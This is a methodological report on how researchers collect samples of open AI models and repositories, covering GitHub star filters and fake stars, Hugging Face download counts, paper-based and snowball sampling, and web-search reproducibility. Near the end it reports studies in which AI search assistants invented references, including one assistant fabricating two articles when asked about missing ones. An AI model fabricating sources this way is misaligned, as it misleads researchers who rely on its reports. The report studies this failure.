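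The most thorough test of star filters is in *The Fault in Our Stars* (Maj, Muroya and colleagues, 2024). The paper first reviews 41 papers from the 2019 to 2021 editions of the main conference on mining software repositories. Of these, 21 used stars to select repositories and 10 used other thresholds. Only 5 used random samples, and 5 gave too little information to tell.

Using the CodeDJ database, Maj and colleagues compared the 1,000 most-starred Java and Python projects with random samples of a million Java and 200,000 Python projects. The median time between first and last commit was 7 days for the randomly sampled Java projects and 2,581 days, about seven years, for the starred ones. For Python, the medians were 46 and 1,440 days.

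Comparing popular projects with seriously developed ones is more useful than comparing them with all projects, which include abandoned coursework. Maj and colleagues removed projects that were tiny, lasted under a week or had fewer than ten commits. This eliminated 71% of the Java projects and 55% of the Python ones, and the starred projects still differed from those that remained. A ten-star minimum removes 98% of the Java projects, so it must discard more than nine in ten of the 29% that passed these basic tests.

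Star filters also let through some projects that researchers want to exclude. Maj and colleagues inspected 200 starred projects that scored lowest on measures such as size and activity, and judged none of them useful for studying code. Of the Python projects, 32% were extremely small and 21% were research artifacts, which people develop elsewhere and upload only to share. Code that accompanies a paper on an AI model probably often falls into the last group.

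### Repeating published studies with other projects

Maj and colleagues also repeated five published studies with different projects. Four of them concerned ordinary software:

| Original finding, from highly starred projects | Result with other projects |
|---|---|
| Only about 2% of repositories have no documentation | Random samples gave clearly different shares |
| Java programmers increasingly write long chains of method calls | Projects with chains of eight rose by 13% among starred projects; in three random samples the change was −2%, 0.6% and 0.7% |
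| A tool that learns a project's formatting style is right 94% of the time | Precision was significantly lower in 3 of 10 random selections, though still about 90% or more |
| Python programmers still add few type annotations (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) | The conclusion held, but the 2021 total fell from nearly 800,000 annotations to under 250,000 |

The method-chain result is the clearest because Maj and colleagues ran the same detector on the starred and the random projects, so the selection explains the gap between them. In the type-annotation study, the filter didn't change the broad conclusion but made one number three times too large.

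The fifth study was about deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. In 2020 Jebnoun and colleagues compared 59 deep-learning projects with 59 general Python projects from a top-starred list. The two groups differed in their number of code smells, patterns that often accompany bugs or maintenance problems, among small and large projects but not among medium-sized ones. By August 2021 Maj and colleagues could still get 57 of the deep-learning projects: 6 small, 13 medium and 38 large. They compared these with a new top-starred set and with three random samples of mature Python projects.

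Comparing three project sizes against four sets gave twelve comparisons. Only two showed a statistically significant difference, both among small projects, one against the top-starred set and one against a random sample. The difference among large projects did not reappear, even with the new top-starred set.

With only six small deep-learning projects, a test can easily miss a real difference, and Jebnoun and colleagues did not fully describe how they prepared the code. The missing result for large projects is harder to explain by sample size. But Maj and colleagues changed only the comparison group. They kept the same deep-learning projects, which Jebnoun and colleagues had chosen partly for their popularity, so the experiment gives no information about less popular ones.

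Five studies are too few to show how often a star filter misleads. Maj and colleagues picked the studies because the code still worked and they could swap the inputs, not because they expected a failure. They conclude that researchers should select by properties of the code, and they propose a five-step protocol.

### Lists of the top 1,000

A "top 1,000" list changes quickly. The method-chain study collected every Java project that appeared in GitHub's list of the 1,000 most-starred over a period of at most two months, and ended up with 2,814. Any single list would have contained only about a third of them.

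Projects rarely lose stars, so changes in popularity can hardly explain that much turnover. Part of it probably came from GitHub's search, which Sourcegraph found can return different results for the same query. Researchers can't rebuild the list later without a dated record of stars. Maj and colleagues also found that many top projects had been inactive for years, because a project keeps its place in the ranking long after people stop working on it.

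### What a star means

*What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) reports a 2017 survey that asked developers why they had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred repositories. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% starred the project to show that they liked it, 51.1% to bookmark it, and only 36.7% because they were using it or had used it (respondents could give more than one reason). Borges and Valente warn that selecting by stars may favour projects with active marketing over well-engineered ones.

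Some stars have no admirer behind them at all. Sellers offer them in batches, usually of 50 or 100, according to He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. To find such stars, He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on GH Archive's records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. The program looks for two patterns:

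- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- At least 50 accounts act together on at least 10 repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least half of the group within 30 days.

Genuine users sometimes match these patterns, and fake accounts also star famous projects as camouflage, so He and colleagues added a stricter test before concluding that a repository had run a campaign. In at least one month, the repository had to gain more than 50 suspected fake stars, and these had to be over half of its new stars. Suspected fake stars also had to exceed 10% of all its stars.

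StarScout, a detector built by He and colleagues, flagged 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the stars given in a month, but in July 2024 one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run a campaign. In a test on a known malware operation, StarScout caught 81% of the 847 repositories involved. He and colleagues could not count false alarms directly, but 90% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a comparison group. This is good evidence that StarScout was right about the repositories that disappeared, which were probably mostly malware, but weaker evidence about the 1,783 still online, which are the ones a researcher might collect.

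Among the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns that were still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing. He et al. classified several hundred of these repositories by hand and put 16.6% under AI, many of them code for academic papers or start-up products. If the proportions in their random sample hold for the rest, roughly 270 AI repositories with suspected campaigns were still online. That is very few compared with the millions of AI projects on GitHub, but 100 fake stars are enough to lift an unknown project over a low star minimum. They would make little difference if the minimum were several thousand.

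Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 15 well-known frameworks for building AI agents, which had 808,042 stars in total. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three criteria: the account that gave it was at most a week old, the account's profile was empty, and the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour. Three frameworks had more than 5% of their stars flagged: Langflow (27.7%), AutoGPT (16.8%) and OpenAI's Agents SDK (5.9%).

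Zhang and colleagues caution that these flagged stars are unusual but not necessarily fake. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, while demonstrations of it were spreading on social media. Someone who joined GitHub that month to look at it could easily have had a new account and an empty profile, and starred it during a busy hour. Zhang and colleagues also state that 60.7% of AutoGPT's flagged stars came during bursts, but according to their counts, that is the percentage of all its stars.

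Even if every flagged star were fake, AutoGPT would keep about 152,000 stars and Langflow about 106,000, so neither would fall below any commonly used minimum. The flagged stars matter more for a study that ranks projects or correlates stars with something else. AutoGPT has about 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars and the LangChain framework has 41, so the same number of stars can reflect very different amounts of participation.

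### Downloads and likes on Hugging Face

Hugging Face shows likes and downloads instead of stars. A like requires a logged-in user to click a button. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, a download is a request for a particular file, usually the small configuration file that goes with the weights. Even a HEAD request counts, which asks only for details such as the file's size, so a program can register a download without fetching the model. For the GGUF format, which people often use to run models on their own computers, every file counts, so copying a whole repository adds several downloads.

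Hugging Face doesn't combine repeated downloads of a model by one person, according to its *Hub documentation*. For datasets, it counts everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. A script that requests a model's configuration file seven times a day would therefore add 210 downloads in a 30-day month, enough on its own to exceed the 200-download minimum that Longpre and colleagues used.

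*The ATOM Report* notes that automated testing, bots and repeated requests inflate download counts, especially for small models. It adds that downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of users from its own copy, and people also get models from other sites such as ModelScope. Even so, the report found that Hugging Face downloads correlated strongly with all the other usage data available to the researchers.

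Likes are much scarcer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected every public model on Hugging Face in February 2026 and removed those less than about six months old or smaller than 300 MiB, which left 967,002. Requiring just two likes cut the number to 66,909, a 93% drop. The models they later call "unpopular" all come from the remaining 7%.

Among the 66,909 models, the rank correlation between all-time likes and downloads over the past 30 days was only 0.36, so the choice of measure affects the findings. Quantised models, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware, made up 14.7% of the most-liked group and 31.1% of the unpopular group. When Wu and colleagues grouped the models by downloads instead, the difference was negligible. Selecting by downloads would therefore give a better estimate of how common compressed models are than selecting by likes, which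 would underestimate it.

### When a popularity filter fits the question

A filter introduces no bias of this kind if the target population is popular projects. In *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning*, Saed, Alam and Roy (2026) used issues and pull requests from 92 repositories with at least 300 stars to study the difficulties of developers who train a shared model without pooling everyone's data. The threshold fits their claim, since they state that the findings describe prominent public projects and may not hold for smaller, newer or private ones.

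Selecting by popularity is even easier to justify in studies of widely used models, because use is so concentrated. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, 50 publishers account for about 80% of all downloads, so a researcher studying what people run can leave out most of the site's models and lose little. Downloads measure use better than stars or likes, since so many people star projects they have never used. But among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters receive 92% of downloads, and automated requests inflate those counts in particular. Ranking by downloads therefore favours small models that software loads automatically over large ones that a company downloads once.

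How researchers choose among the projects above a threshold also matters. The median repository has 211 stars in the random sample that Hora and colleagues drew, and 3,098 in the code-style study that worked down the Java ranking. Díaz and colleagues also sampled below the threshold, which required 3,000 more repositories but let them report that the popular group's 65.3% was three times the figure for the whole population.

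## Collecting models through papers and citations

Researchers can use academic papers to find models without GitHub's search or star counts. Some take model names from a published literature review, as Liu and colleagues did for most of their 52 models. Others collect the code that conference papers link to. A third method, snowballing, starts from a few known papers and follows citations to more.

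| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Models it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names from a review | Papers on one subject, up to a cut-off date | The models those papers used, open or closed | Models that none of the papers used, such as those released just before the cut-off |
| Code from conference papers | Papers from chosen conferences | Repositories that the papers' authors published | Models without a paper, or with a paper published elsewhere, such as a company's technical report |
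| Snowballing | A few known papers | Papers that cite them or that they cite | Models without a paper, and models whose papers have no chain of citations to the starting set |

All three favour work in English. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers, which they note mainly covers English-language publications.

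### Models named in papers

A literature review can include a model that has no paper of its own if published work has used it, but such use takes time to appear. Trišović and colleagues linked 1,629 models to 522,248 papers that cite them, and found that scientists in every field tend to use models at least three years older than their own paper. The average age was 3.3 years in linguistics and 6.0 years in physics.

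Newer models seem to spread faster. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models and found that their use in papers peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 2.0 years for those from 2022 and 1.5 years for those from 2023. The review that Liu and colleagues used stopped at January 2024, when, by these figures, models from 2022 were just reaching their peak and those from 2023 had not yet reached it.

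Selection may explain part of the trend toward earlier peaks in newer models. The data end in 2025, so they cannot show whether a model from 2023 will peak after four years. Trišović also required at least three years of recorded use, which excluded models that scientists quickly dropped. Newer models still peaked earlier when Trišović varied the minimum age, so the direction of the trend is probably right even if the exact figures are not.

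Trišović and colleagues estimate that counting citations overstates the use of models in science by 160%, because many papers mention a model only as background. Citation counts also miss some use, because scientists often use software without citing it, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026). That study instead searched the text of open-access journals for phrases such as "Hugging Face" and "pre-trained model". It then kept only papers that others had cited at least once, which cut 17,364 papers to 14,998 and probably removed recent ones in particular.

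*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) used a language model to extract model names from the full text of 74,029 papers on language technology. In a manual check of 425 extracted names, 94.6% were correct. This measures precision but not recall, because the check did not cover names that the language model missed.

Even a perfect record of use would contain a different mix of models from a list of models. Vision models, which analyse images, account for 62% of the scientific use that Trišović and colleagues recorded, but only 18% of the models in their database. Listing each model once avoids most of this imbalance, though widely used models are still much more likely to be included.

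### Code linked from conference papers

*What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the issues that people post on AI projects. It drew its repositories from Papers with Code, a website where volunteers linked AI papers to their code. The study covered ten leading AI conferences from 2013 to 2022 and kept only repositories that the site marked as official, meaning that the paper's own authors had provided them. This gave 652 repositories, 639 of them on GitHub. A manual check confirmed that 576 of the GitHub repositories were official, and about a tenth failed.

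Yang and colleagues' 652 repositories are surprisingly few for ten large conferences over ten years. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used the same site in January 2024 and found more than 108,000 papers that had appeared on the preprint site arXiv since 2019 and had an official GitHub repository. Habibi did not restrict the search to certain conferences, which explains some of the difference. But leading AI conferences accept thousands of papers a year, so Yang and colleagues' queries probably returned only part of what the site held.

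Their dataset is also overwhelmingly academic. Companies own only 63 of the 576 repositories, but these are much busier:

| Average per repository | Academic (513) | Company (63) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 233 | 2,749 |
| Contributors | 2 | 41 |
| Issues | 23 | 258 |

By these averages, companies own 11% of the repositories but more than half of the issues. The exact share is uncertain because the averages imply about 27,800 issues in total, more than the 24,953 that Yang and colleagues report. To find out what people ask about, Yang and colleagues drew 384 issues at random from the whole pool. Runtime errors were the most common type, at 23%. That is a fair estimate for the pool of issues, but it may be wrong for the typical repository, which belongs to an academic group and has few issues. About a fifth of the repositories have no issues.

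A list of papers also includes many that present a training method or a benchmark instead of a model. *Constructing BERT Models* (2026), a study of the family of language models that began with Google's BERT, collected 477,718 papers from Papers with Code and another index. The word "BERT" appeared in 9,485 abstracts, but the study identified only 4,208 papers as about the model.

### What happened to Papers with Code

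Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. Hugging Face then added a Trending Papers section, which shows popular papers with links to their code. Researchers can't use it the way Yang and colleagues used Papers with Code, because it doesn't list all papers from a conference.

Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves the old data. It contains about 576,000 papers and 300,000 links between papers and code, so at most about half of the papers can have a link. The archive is useful for repeating earlier studies, but it doesn't cover models released after the closure.

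A new site under the same name opened in May 2026. Niels (2026), a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, says in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that it accepts GitHub repositories and blog posts as well as papers. One of its entries is DeepSeek-v4, which is not on arXiv and would have failed Habibi's filter. The new site can include some models that paper-based lists miss, but somebody has to submit them. When adding benchmark results, Niels started with models that Hugging Face's Transformers library already supports, which favours established models. Researchers who name "Papers with Code" as their source now have to specify which site they used and when they collected the data.

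### Epoch AI's model database

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a database of AI models that many studies use as a ready-made list. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can enter if reliable documentation shows that it exists and matters to machine learning, if it learns from data, and if its developers actually trained it. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets at least one further criterion:

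- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of real interest
- historical significance
- equal importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Only 30% of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's *Records* are labeled notable, so a study of all the models covers a very different set from a study of the notable ones. Epoch AI has also raised the citation threshold for notability. In 2024 its *Epoch Database Guide* put the threshold at 1,000, and its data download page still gives that figure. A model with 2,000 citations meets the old threshold but has to qualify some other way under the new one.

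Epoch AI's database depends less on papers than a literature review does. Epoch AI follows news coverage and company releases, runs a weekly automated web search, and accepts an announcement as documentation if a model has no paper. But it also finds models through highly cited publications and the bibliographies of notable papers, and it listed Papers with Code among its sources. Its coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, while lesser-known ones can take months. For a family of related models, it prefers the version that took the most computing power to train, whereas Liu and colleagues counted every version separately.

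Trišović and colleagues selected their 1,629 models from 2,100 entries in Epoch AI's database. They classed 48% as open-weight, 8.6% as available only through an API and 26% as unreleased, and found no documentation of access for the other 18%. The 48% figure covers models prominent enough for Epoch AI to record. Including everything on Hugging Face as well would bring the open-weight share close to 100%.

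### How many models have a paper

Researchers have only partly measured how many released models have a paper. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) examined 132 documents that describe models on GitHub, Hugging Face and elsewhere. In 45 of them (34%), the developers linked to an academic paper without summarising it. Other documents may have both linked to a paper and summarised it, so at least 34% of that collection links to a paper.

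Epoch AI's database has an abstract for 85% of its models, which suggests that at least that share have a publication. The share is certainly lower among models in general, because Epoch AI finds many of its entries by reading the literature.

Wu and colleagues found more arXiv links on the Hugging Face pages of popular models than on those of unpopular ones, and 16 of the 18 popular pages they reviewed by hand listed an arXiv paper. Collecting models through papers therefore favors popular models, even when researchers set no popularity threshold. It also probably excludes most of the compressed and lightly retrained copies on the site, since few people write a paper about a copy. Excluding these copies helps a study of original models but leaves a serious gap in a study of what people upload.

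### Why snowballing favours well-connected models

Researchers can find a paper through any other paper that cites it, so frequently cited papers are easier to find. Baltes and Ralph warn that snowballing favours well-connected items and can lead researchers into a small, closely linked part of the population.

The following example of five invented models shows the size of the effect. The only citation links among their papers are between A and each of the other four, and between B and C.

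| Model | Links | Publishes its training data | Visits out of 10 | Weight per visit | Weighted visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Yes | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | Yes | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | No | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true share of models that publish their training data is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Suppose a researcher moves from model to model by picking one of the current model's links at random. In the long run, the number of visits to each model is proportional to its links, so 6 out of 10 visits go to A or B and the researcher would report 60%. Dividing each visit by the model's number of links (d) cancels the advantage, and the result is 2 out of 5 again. In general:

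estimated share = (sum of 1/d over visits to models with the trait) / (sum of 1/d over all visits)

This is a standard estimator for respondent-driven sampling, a form of snowballing in which participants recruit people they know. Researchers use it to survey groups for which no list exists. Baltes and Ralph describe precautions that go with the formula. Researchers start with varied participants who don't know each other, let each one recruit only about three people, and continue for many rounds, perhaps 20, until the make-up of the sample stops changing. A researcher collecting AI models could similarly start from papers in different fields and countries and follow three randomly chosen citations from each.

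Ordinary snowballing works differently, because the researcher follows every link and records each model once. With enough rounds, the researcher would find all five models, so the bias comes from stopping early. If the researcher picks one of the five at random and adds only the models directly linked to it, A always gets in, B and C each get in three times out of five, and D and E each get in twice out of five. These chances are proportional to d + 1, where d is the model's number of links, so the right weight here is 1/(d + 1). The weights depend on the procedure the researcher followed, and searching reference lists requires a different count from searching for later papers that cite the known ones.

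The correction is also less reliable than it looks. Baltes and Ralph cite Goel and Salganik's finding that respondent-driven sampling is "substantially less accurate than generally acknowledged", and mention criticism that its margins of error are too narrow. One reason is that linked items tend to be alike. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, so 100 papers from one chain of citations contain less information than 100 papers drawn at random.

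A few models can also dominate the weighted estimate. If a sample contains nine models with 100 links each and one with a single link, the single-link model gets 92% of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that model has the trait.

The weights need accurate link counts, which are often missing or wrong. Epoch AI has citation counts for only 40% of its models. Trišović and colleagues at first found that 62% of open-access papers lacked the citation data they needed, and traced this to a fault in Semantic Scholar's API, which sometimes dropped results when a program requested 200 or more papers at once. A model without a paper has no citation links, so snowballing can't find it and weighting can't correct for its absence.

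## Collecting models through web search engines

A web search can find a model that has no paper, few stars and an uninformative repository name, as long as somebody has written about it online. Liu and colleagues used Google to add seven models missing from the literature review by Hou and colleagues. But a search for "open-source large language models" mostly returns articles, documentation and company pages, so the researcher has to pick out the model names and then look for each model's code or weights.

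Popularity affects the list of models at two stages. People who write articles about open models mostly choose ones they have heard of, and the search engine then determines which articles the researcher sees first. Search engines rank pages by keyword matches and site authority, among other criteria, according to *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025). A well-documented model from a small laboratory can easily be overlooked at both stages.

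Search results also depend on the wording of the query. Developers describe similar releases as "open-source", "open-weight" or just "open", and a search for one term may miss articles that use another. As on GitHub, English queries tend to miss models that people discuss mainly in other languages.

### Multivocal reviews and when to stop reading

In software research, a multivocal literature review combines academic papers with blogs, documentation and announcements. Liu and colleagues followed this approach in their last Google search. In the standard guide, *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) advise an informal search beforehand to collect synonyms. They also recommend searching specialised websites, following links between pages and asking people in the field directly, as well as using general search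 engines.

They also advise judging each source by its author's expertise and the publisher's control over content, which puts blogs in the least credible group. This ranking makes sense for a review of evidence, but a developer's blog post can be the best source for a list of models, because the researcher can check the claim by opening the repository.

With academic databases, researchers can usually read every match. That is rarely possible on the web, so Garousi and colleagues offer three stopping rules:

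- Stop when the results bring up no new concepts (theoretical saturation).
- Read only a fixed number of top results (bounded effort).
- Read everything (evidence exhaustion).

For a review about automating software tests, Google reported 1,330,000 hits. The reviewers read the first 100 and continued only if the last page of those contained something relevant.

Theoretical saturation works better for ideas than for models. Twenty blog posts may cover every common reason for automating a test, but reading about other open models doesn't make up for missing one. Search ranking can also make a list look complete too early. Suppose the first three pages of results give 12, 5 and 2 new names, the next two give none, and the sixth gives 3 from a regional laboratory. A researcher who stops after two pages without a new name would miss those 3.

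Coleman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for Programme theories for a realist evaluation*, measured how much the number of search result pages screened matters. They identified ten key documents explaining how tools for assessing patients' risk of pressure ulcers are supposed to help nurses. The first five result pages of two Google searches contained seven of these. When they repeated the searches two years later, all ten appeared within the first twelve pages.

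Seven out of ten probably overstates Google's recall, because six of the ten documents were on the list only because Google had found them. The other four came from academic databases or a researcher's own files, and only one of them appeared in Google's first five pages. Four documents are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap between 70% and 25% shows why researchers need to check a search against a list that it didn't help to build.

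### Same query, different results

Coleman and colleagues had two people run the same two Google searches in the same building within two hours, neither logged in. Across five pages of results, 6 references for one query and 22 for the other appeared in only one person's results.

Search results can depend on the searcher's location. Cooper, Lorenc and Schauberger (2021), in *What you see depends on where you sit*, ran the same search about a leukaemia drug from twelve countries on the same day, using a virtual private network to change their apparent location. They found 43 items in total, but only 19 appeared in every country. No country returned more than 22, so a researcher searching from any one of them would have seen about half. The study covers one narrow medical query, and searches for AI models may vary more or less by location.

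Damião and colleagues compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo using programs that imitated users in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Results tended to differ more between locations than within them, and the differences grew when the browser was also set to the local language. Visiting 20 websites beforehand increased the differences further, but this effect was statistically significant only on Google. Searches for AI models are probably closer to the study's everyday queries, such as "how to tie a tie", than to its queries about the Israel–Palestine conflict, which produced the largest differences.

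*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) separated personal differences in search results from random ones, using data from 2012 and 2013. In the experiment, 200 Google users and 100 Bing users ran the same searches as newly created control accounts. On Google, a user's results were 11.7% more likely to differ from a control's than two controls' results were to differ from each other. The figure for Bing was 15.8%. Results lower on the page varied more, which is a problem for researchers who look there for obscure models. The browser and operating system made no difference, but Google now lists device type among the things that can affect results.

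The same experiment found that a Google search could affect the results of the next one if the two were less than ten minutes apart. If Google still works this way, someone who searches for "Llama" and then immediately for "open models" could get results skewed towards Llama.

Search results also change over time. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) compared results for about 300 queries at 73 points in time and found that the lists overlapped less as the time between them grew.

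### Reproducibility in systematic reviews

Ćurković and Košec (2018), in *Bubble effect*, argue that these differences bring selection bias into systematic reviews and make them hard to reproduce. Both points are fair, but reviews that leave out the web can miss relevant documents. Coleman and colleagues found only two of their ten key documents in academic databases, where they had to screen 1,395 records per key document found, compared with about 10 on Google. A search limited to academic databases would miss even more when looking for models without a paper.

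Searches of academic databases aren't perfectly repeatable either. For *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two specialists each repeated 43 database searches from published reviews. One specialist got a number of records more than 10% different from the original in 58% of the searches, and the other did in 49%. In *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature*, simultaneous searches from different institutions gave consistent results on PubMed and Scopus but not on Google Scholar or Web of Science.

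Poor reporting makes web searches harder to repeat. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 by three organisations that specialise in rigorous reviews. Of the 308 that searched Google or Google Scholar by keyword, 197 (64%) gave only minimal details, such as the search terms or the date. Only 86 reported how many results or pages the reviewers screened, 9 used private browsing to reduce personalisation, and 5 described a rule for stopping after a run of irrelevant results.

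Liu and colleagues likewise give examples of their keywords for the last Google search, but do not report its date or location, how many pages they read, or when they stopped. If another team ran a similar search and found different models, nobody could tell why.

### Why the hit count is not a population size

Researchers can mistake Google's estimated number of results for the total number of models when calculating coverage. If a search for open-source language models reports 2 million results and a researcher has found 52 models, the dataset may seem to cover almost nothing.

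Google's estimates of the number of search results are very unreliable. In *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, Davis (2015) searched for an exact phrase, and Google reported "About 2,840,000 results" but returned only 40. Eighteen days later, the same search reported about 119,000 and returned 28. Google's search liaison called the counts "really broad estimates", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* (2024), and the company had by then moved them into a menu.

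Even an exact count of search results would measure pages rather than models, since a famous model can appear on a million pages and a single page can list a hundred obscure ones. Researchers also cannot use the counts to tell which of two models is better known, because each count may be wrong by a different factor.

### The end of the search interfaces

Researchers could run many queries through a search engine's API, as they do with GitHub's. Microsoft shut down its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025 and directed customers to a service that gives AI agents web data as the agents write answers.

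Google's equivalent, the *Custom Search JSON API*, no longer accepts new customers and will end for existing ones on 1 January 2027. Until then, existing customers get 100 free queries a day and pay $5 per 1,000 beyond that, up to 10,000 a day. New search engines built with Google's tools can search at most 50 chosen web domains, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. Anyone who needs the whole web has to contact Google, and heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that there is no public price list.

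A search engine limited to 50 domains could cover GitHub, Hugging Face and the websites of known AI companies. It would be useful for checking names, but it can't find models on sites the researcher didn't think to include, and finding those models is the main reason for searching the web.

The closures also make older studies harder to repeat. Researchers can still enter a published query on Google's website, but search APIs have sometimes returned different results from the website. If the new results differ from the original ones, the cause could be the date, the location or the change of tool. What the first team saw can be checked only against saved copies of the original results, so researchers with access to Google's API should export their results before January.

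### Asking an AI assistant for a list

Researchers can now ask an AI assistant with web search to "list all open-source language models released in 2025". The assistant runs several queries, reads some of the results and writes a list. The list still depends on a search engine's ranking, and also on the assistant's choices about what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop.

Tests on other subjects give some idea of how complete such a list would be. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) gave AI systems 200 tasks that required collecting many facts into a table. The best system got 5% of the tables completely right, while people who checked each other's work could get nearly all of them right. By July 2026, *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a group of cooperating agents, scored 76.9 out of 100 for individual items on the same benchmark and 59.7 for whole rows. These are F1 scores, which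 combine precision and recall and give credit for partly correct tables, so they can't be compared directly with the 5%.

Assistants seem better at finding names than at filling in details. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) asked twenty agents to list complete sets in Korean, such as all the members of a league, with several facts about each. In one example the score was 92.8 for the members and 53.7 for complete rows, and neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap. An assistant might therefore name most well-known open models but get some of their licences or release dates wrong. Even the 92.8 is probably too optimistic for open-source models, because they have no fixed, published membership list as a league does.

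Results are much worse when there is no such list to find. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. In a later test of three newer agents, the best figure rose to 25.1%, mostly because the agents listed more papers, which lowered their precision. Experts also leave out some relevant papers, so some of the papers counted as errors may be reasonable choices, but this does less to explain why the agents missed most of the papers the experts cited.

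AI assistants, like people, struggle to decide when to stop searching. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists premature stopping as a type of error and gives exhaustive counting as the example. In *DeepSearchQA* (2026), agents often had the opposite problem and inflated their lists because they failed to recognise that two entries were the same thing. This mistake is easy to make with AI models that have several versions and many compressed copies.

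AI assistants sometimes invent items, especially in long lists. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a 2026 test on heart disease research, no tool invented a reference when asked for ten or fewer. When asked for more, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh entry, and nine were on a broad, emerging topic. Open-source AI is also broad and fast-changing, and a complete list of its models would have far more than eleven entries.

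In the dental study *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, the same search returned 124 articles by hand and 114 with ChatGPT Deep Research. ChatGPT then reported 13 eligible articles but listed only 11, and when the researchers asked about the missing two, it invented them.

Newer assistants will probably do better than those in these tests, but researchers still need to open the repository or model page for every entry. They can also estimate recall against a known list, as with a GitHub search. A private list would be a fairer test than the 52 models from Liu and colleagues, because the assistant could find that paper online and copy the names.

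### A minimal search log

A search log lets readers see where the list of models came from and what might explain a different result, although it doesn't make a web search repeatable. The entries in this example are invented.

| What to record | Example | What it lets others judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact query | "open-weight language model" 2026 | Which terms the search could miss |
| Engine and access | Google website, private window, logged out, laptop | Effects of personalisation or of using an API |
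| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 10:15 UTC | Changes in the results since then |
| Location and language | Lisbon; browser and query in English | Which local results the researcher may not have seen |
| Pages read and stopping rule | 10 pages, 94 results; limit set in advance | How far down the ranking the search went |
| Items kept | 37 models, 7 of them not found by earlier searches | What this search added |
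| Items rejected, with reasons | 21 models: 12 closed, 6 without public code, 3 duplicates | Whether the inclusion rules were applied consistently |

Each query needs its own row in the search log and a saved copy of the result pages. For queries to an AI assistant, the log should also include the product and model version, the full prompt, the complete answer and the links it gave.

Researchers often leave out the rejected items, but including them makes the dataset useful to people who define open source differently. In this example, someone studying open-weight models could check the six models without public code and add any with available weights, instead of repeating the search.

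## Models that are not in public GitHub repositories

Liu and colleagues searched the web as well as GitHub, but included a model only if they could find its GitHub repository. That rule excludes models whose developers published only the weights, kept the code on another site or their own server, never made it public, or later deleted it. Researchers can learn much more about some of these models than others. For example, anyone can list the public models on Hugging Face, but private projects show up only in GitHub's own totals.

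### Hugging Face as a sampling frame

Unlike GitHub's search, Hugging Face doesn't cap the total number of results. Its API returns up to 1,000 models at a time with a link to the next batch, so a program can follow the links until it has every public model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected 1.86 million models this way. Wu and colleagues collected 2,669,509 on 28 February 2026, only nine of them duplicates. Laufer and colleagues' dataset takes up about 10 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop, including the text of every model card (the page where developers document a model).

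With a complete list, a researcher can draw a random sample and state what share of the site it covers, which isn't possible with GitHub's search.

The list goes out of date quickly, however. Developers created 27% of Wu and colleagues' models in September 2025 or later, so a list made that August would have lacked them. Creation dates are also unreliable for older models. Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to everything already on the site, so a chart of new models per month shows a huge false peak in March 2022.

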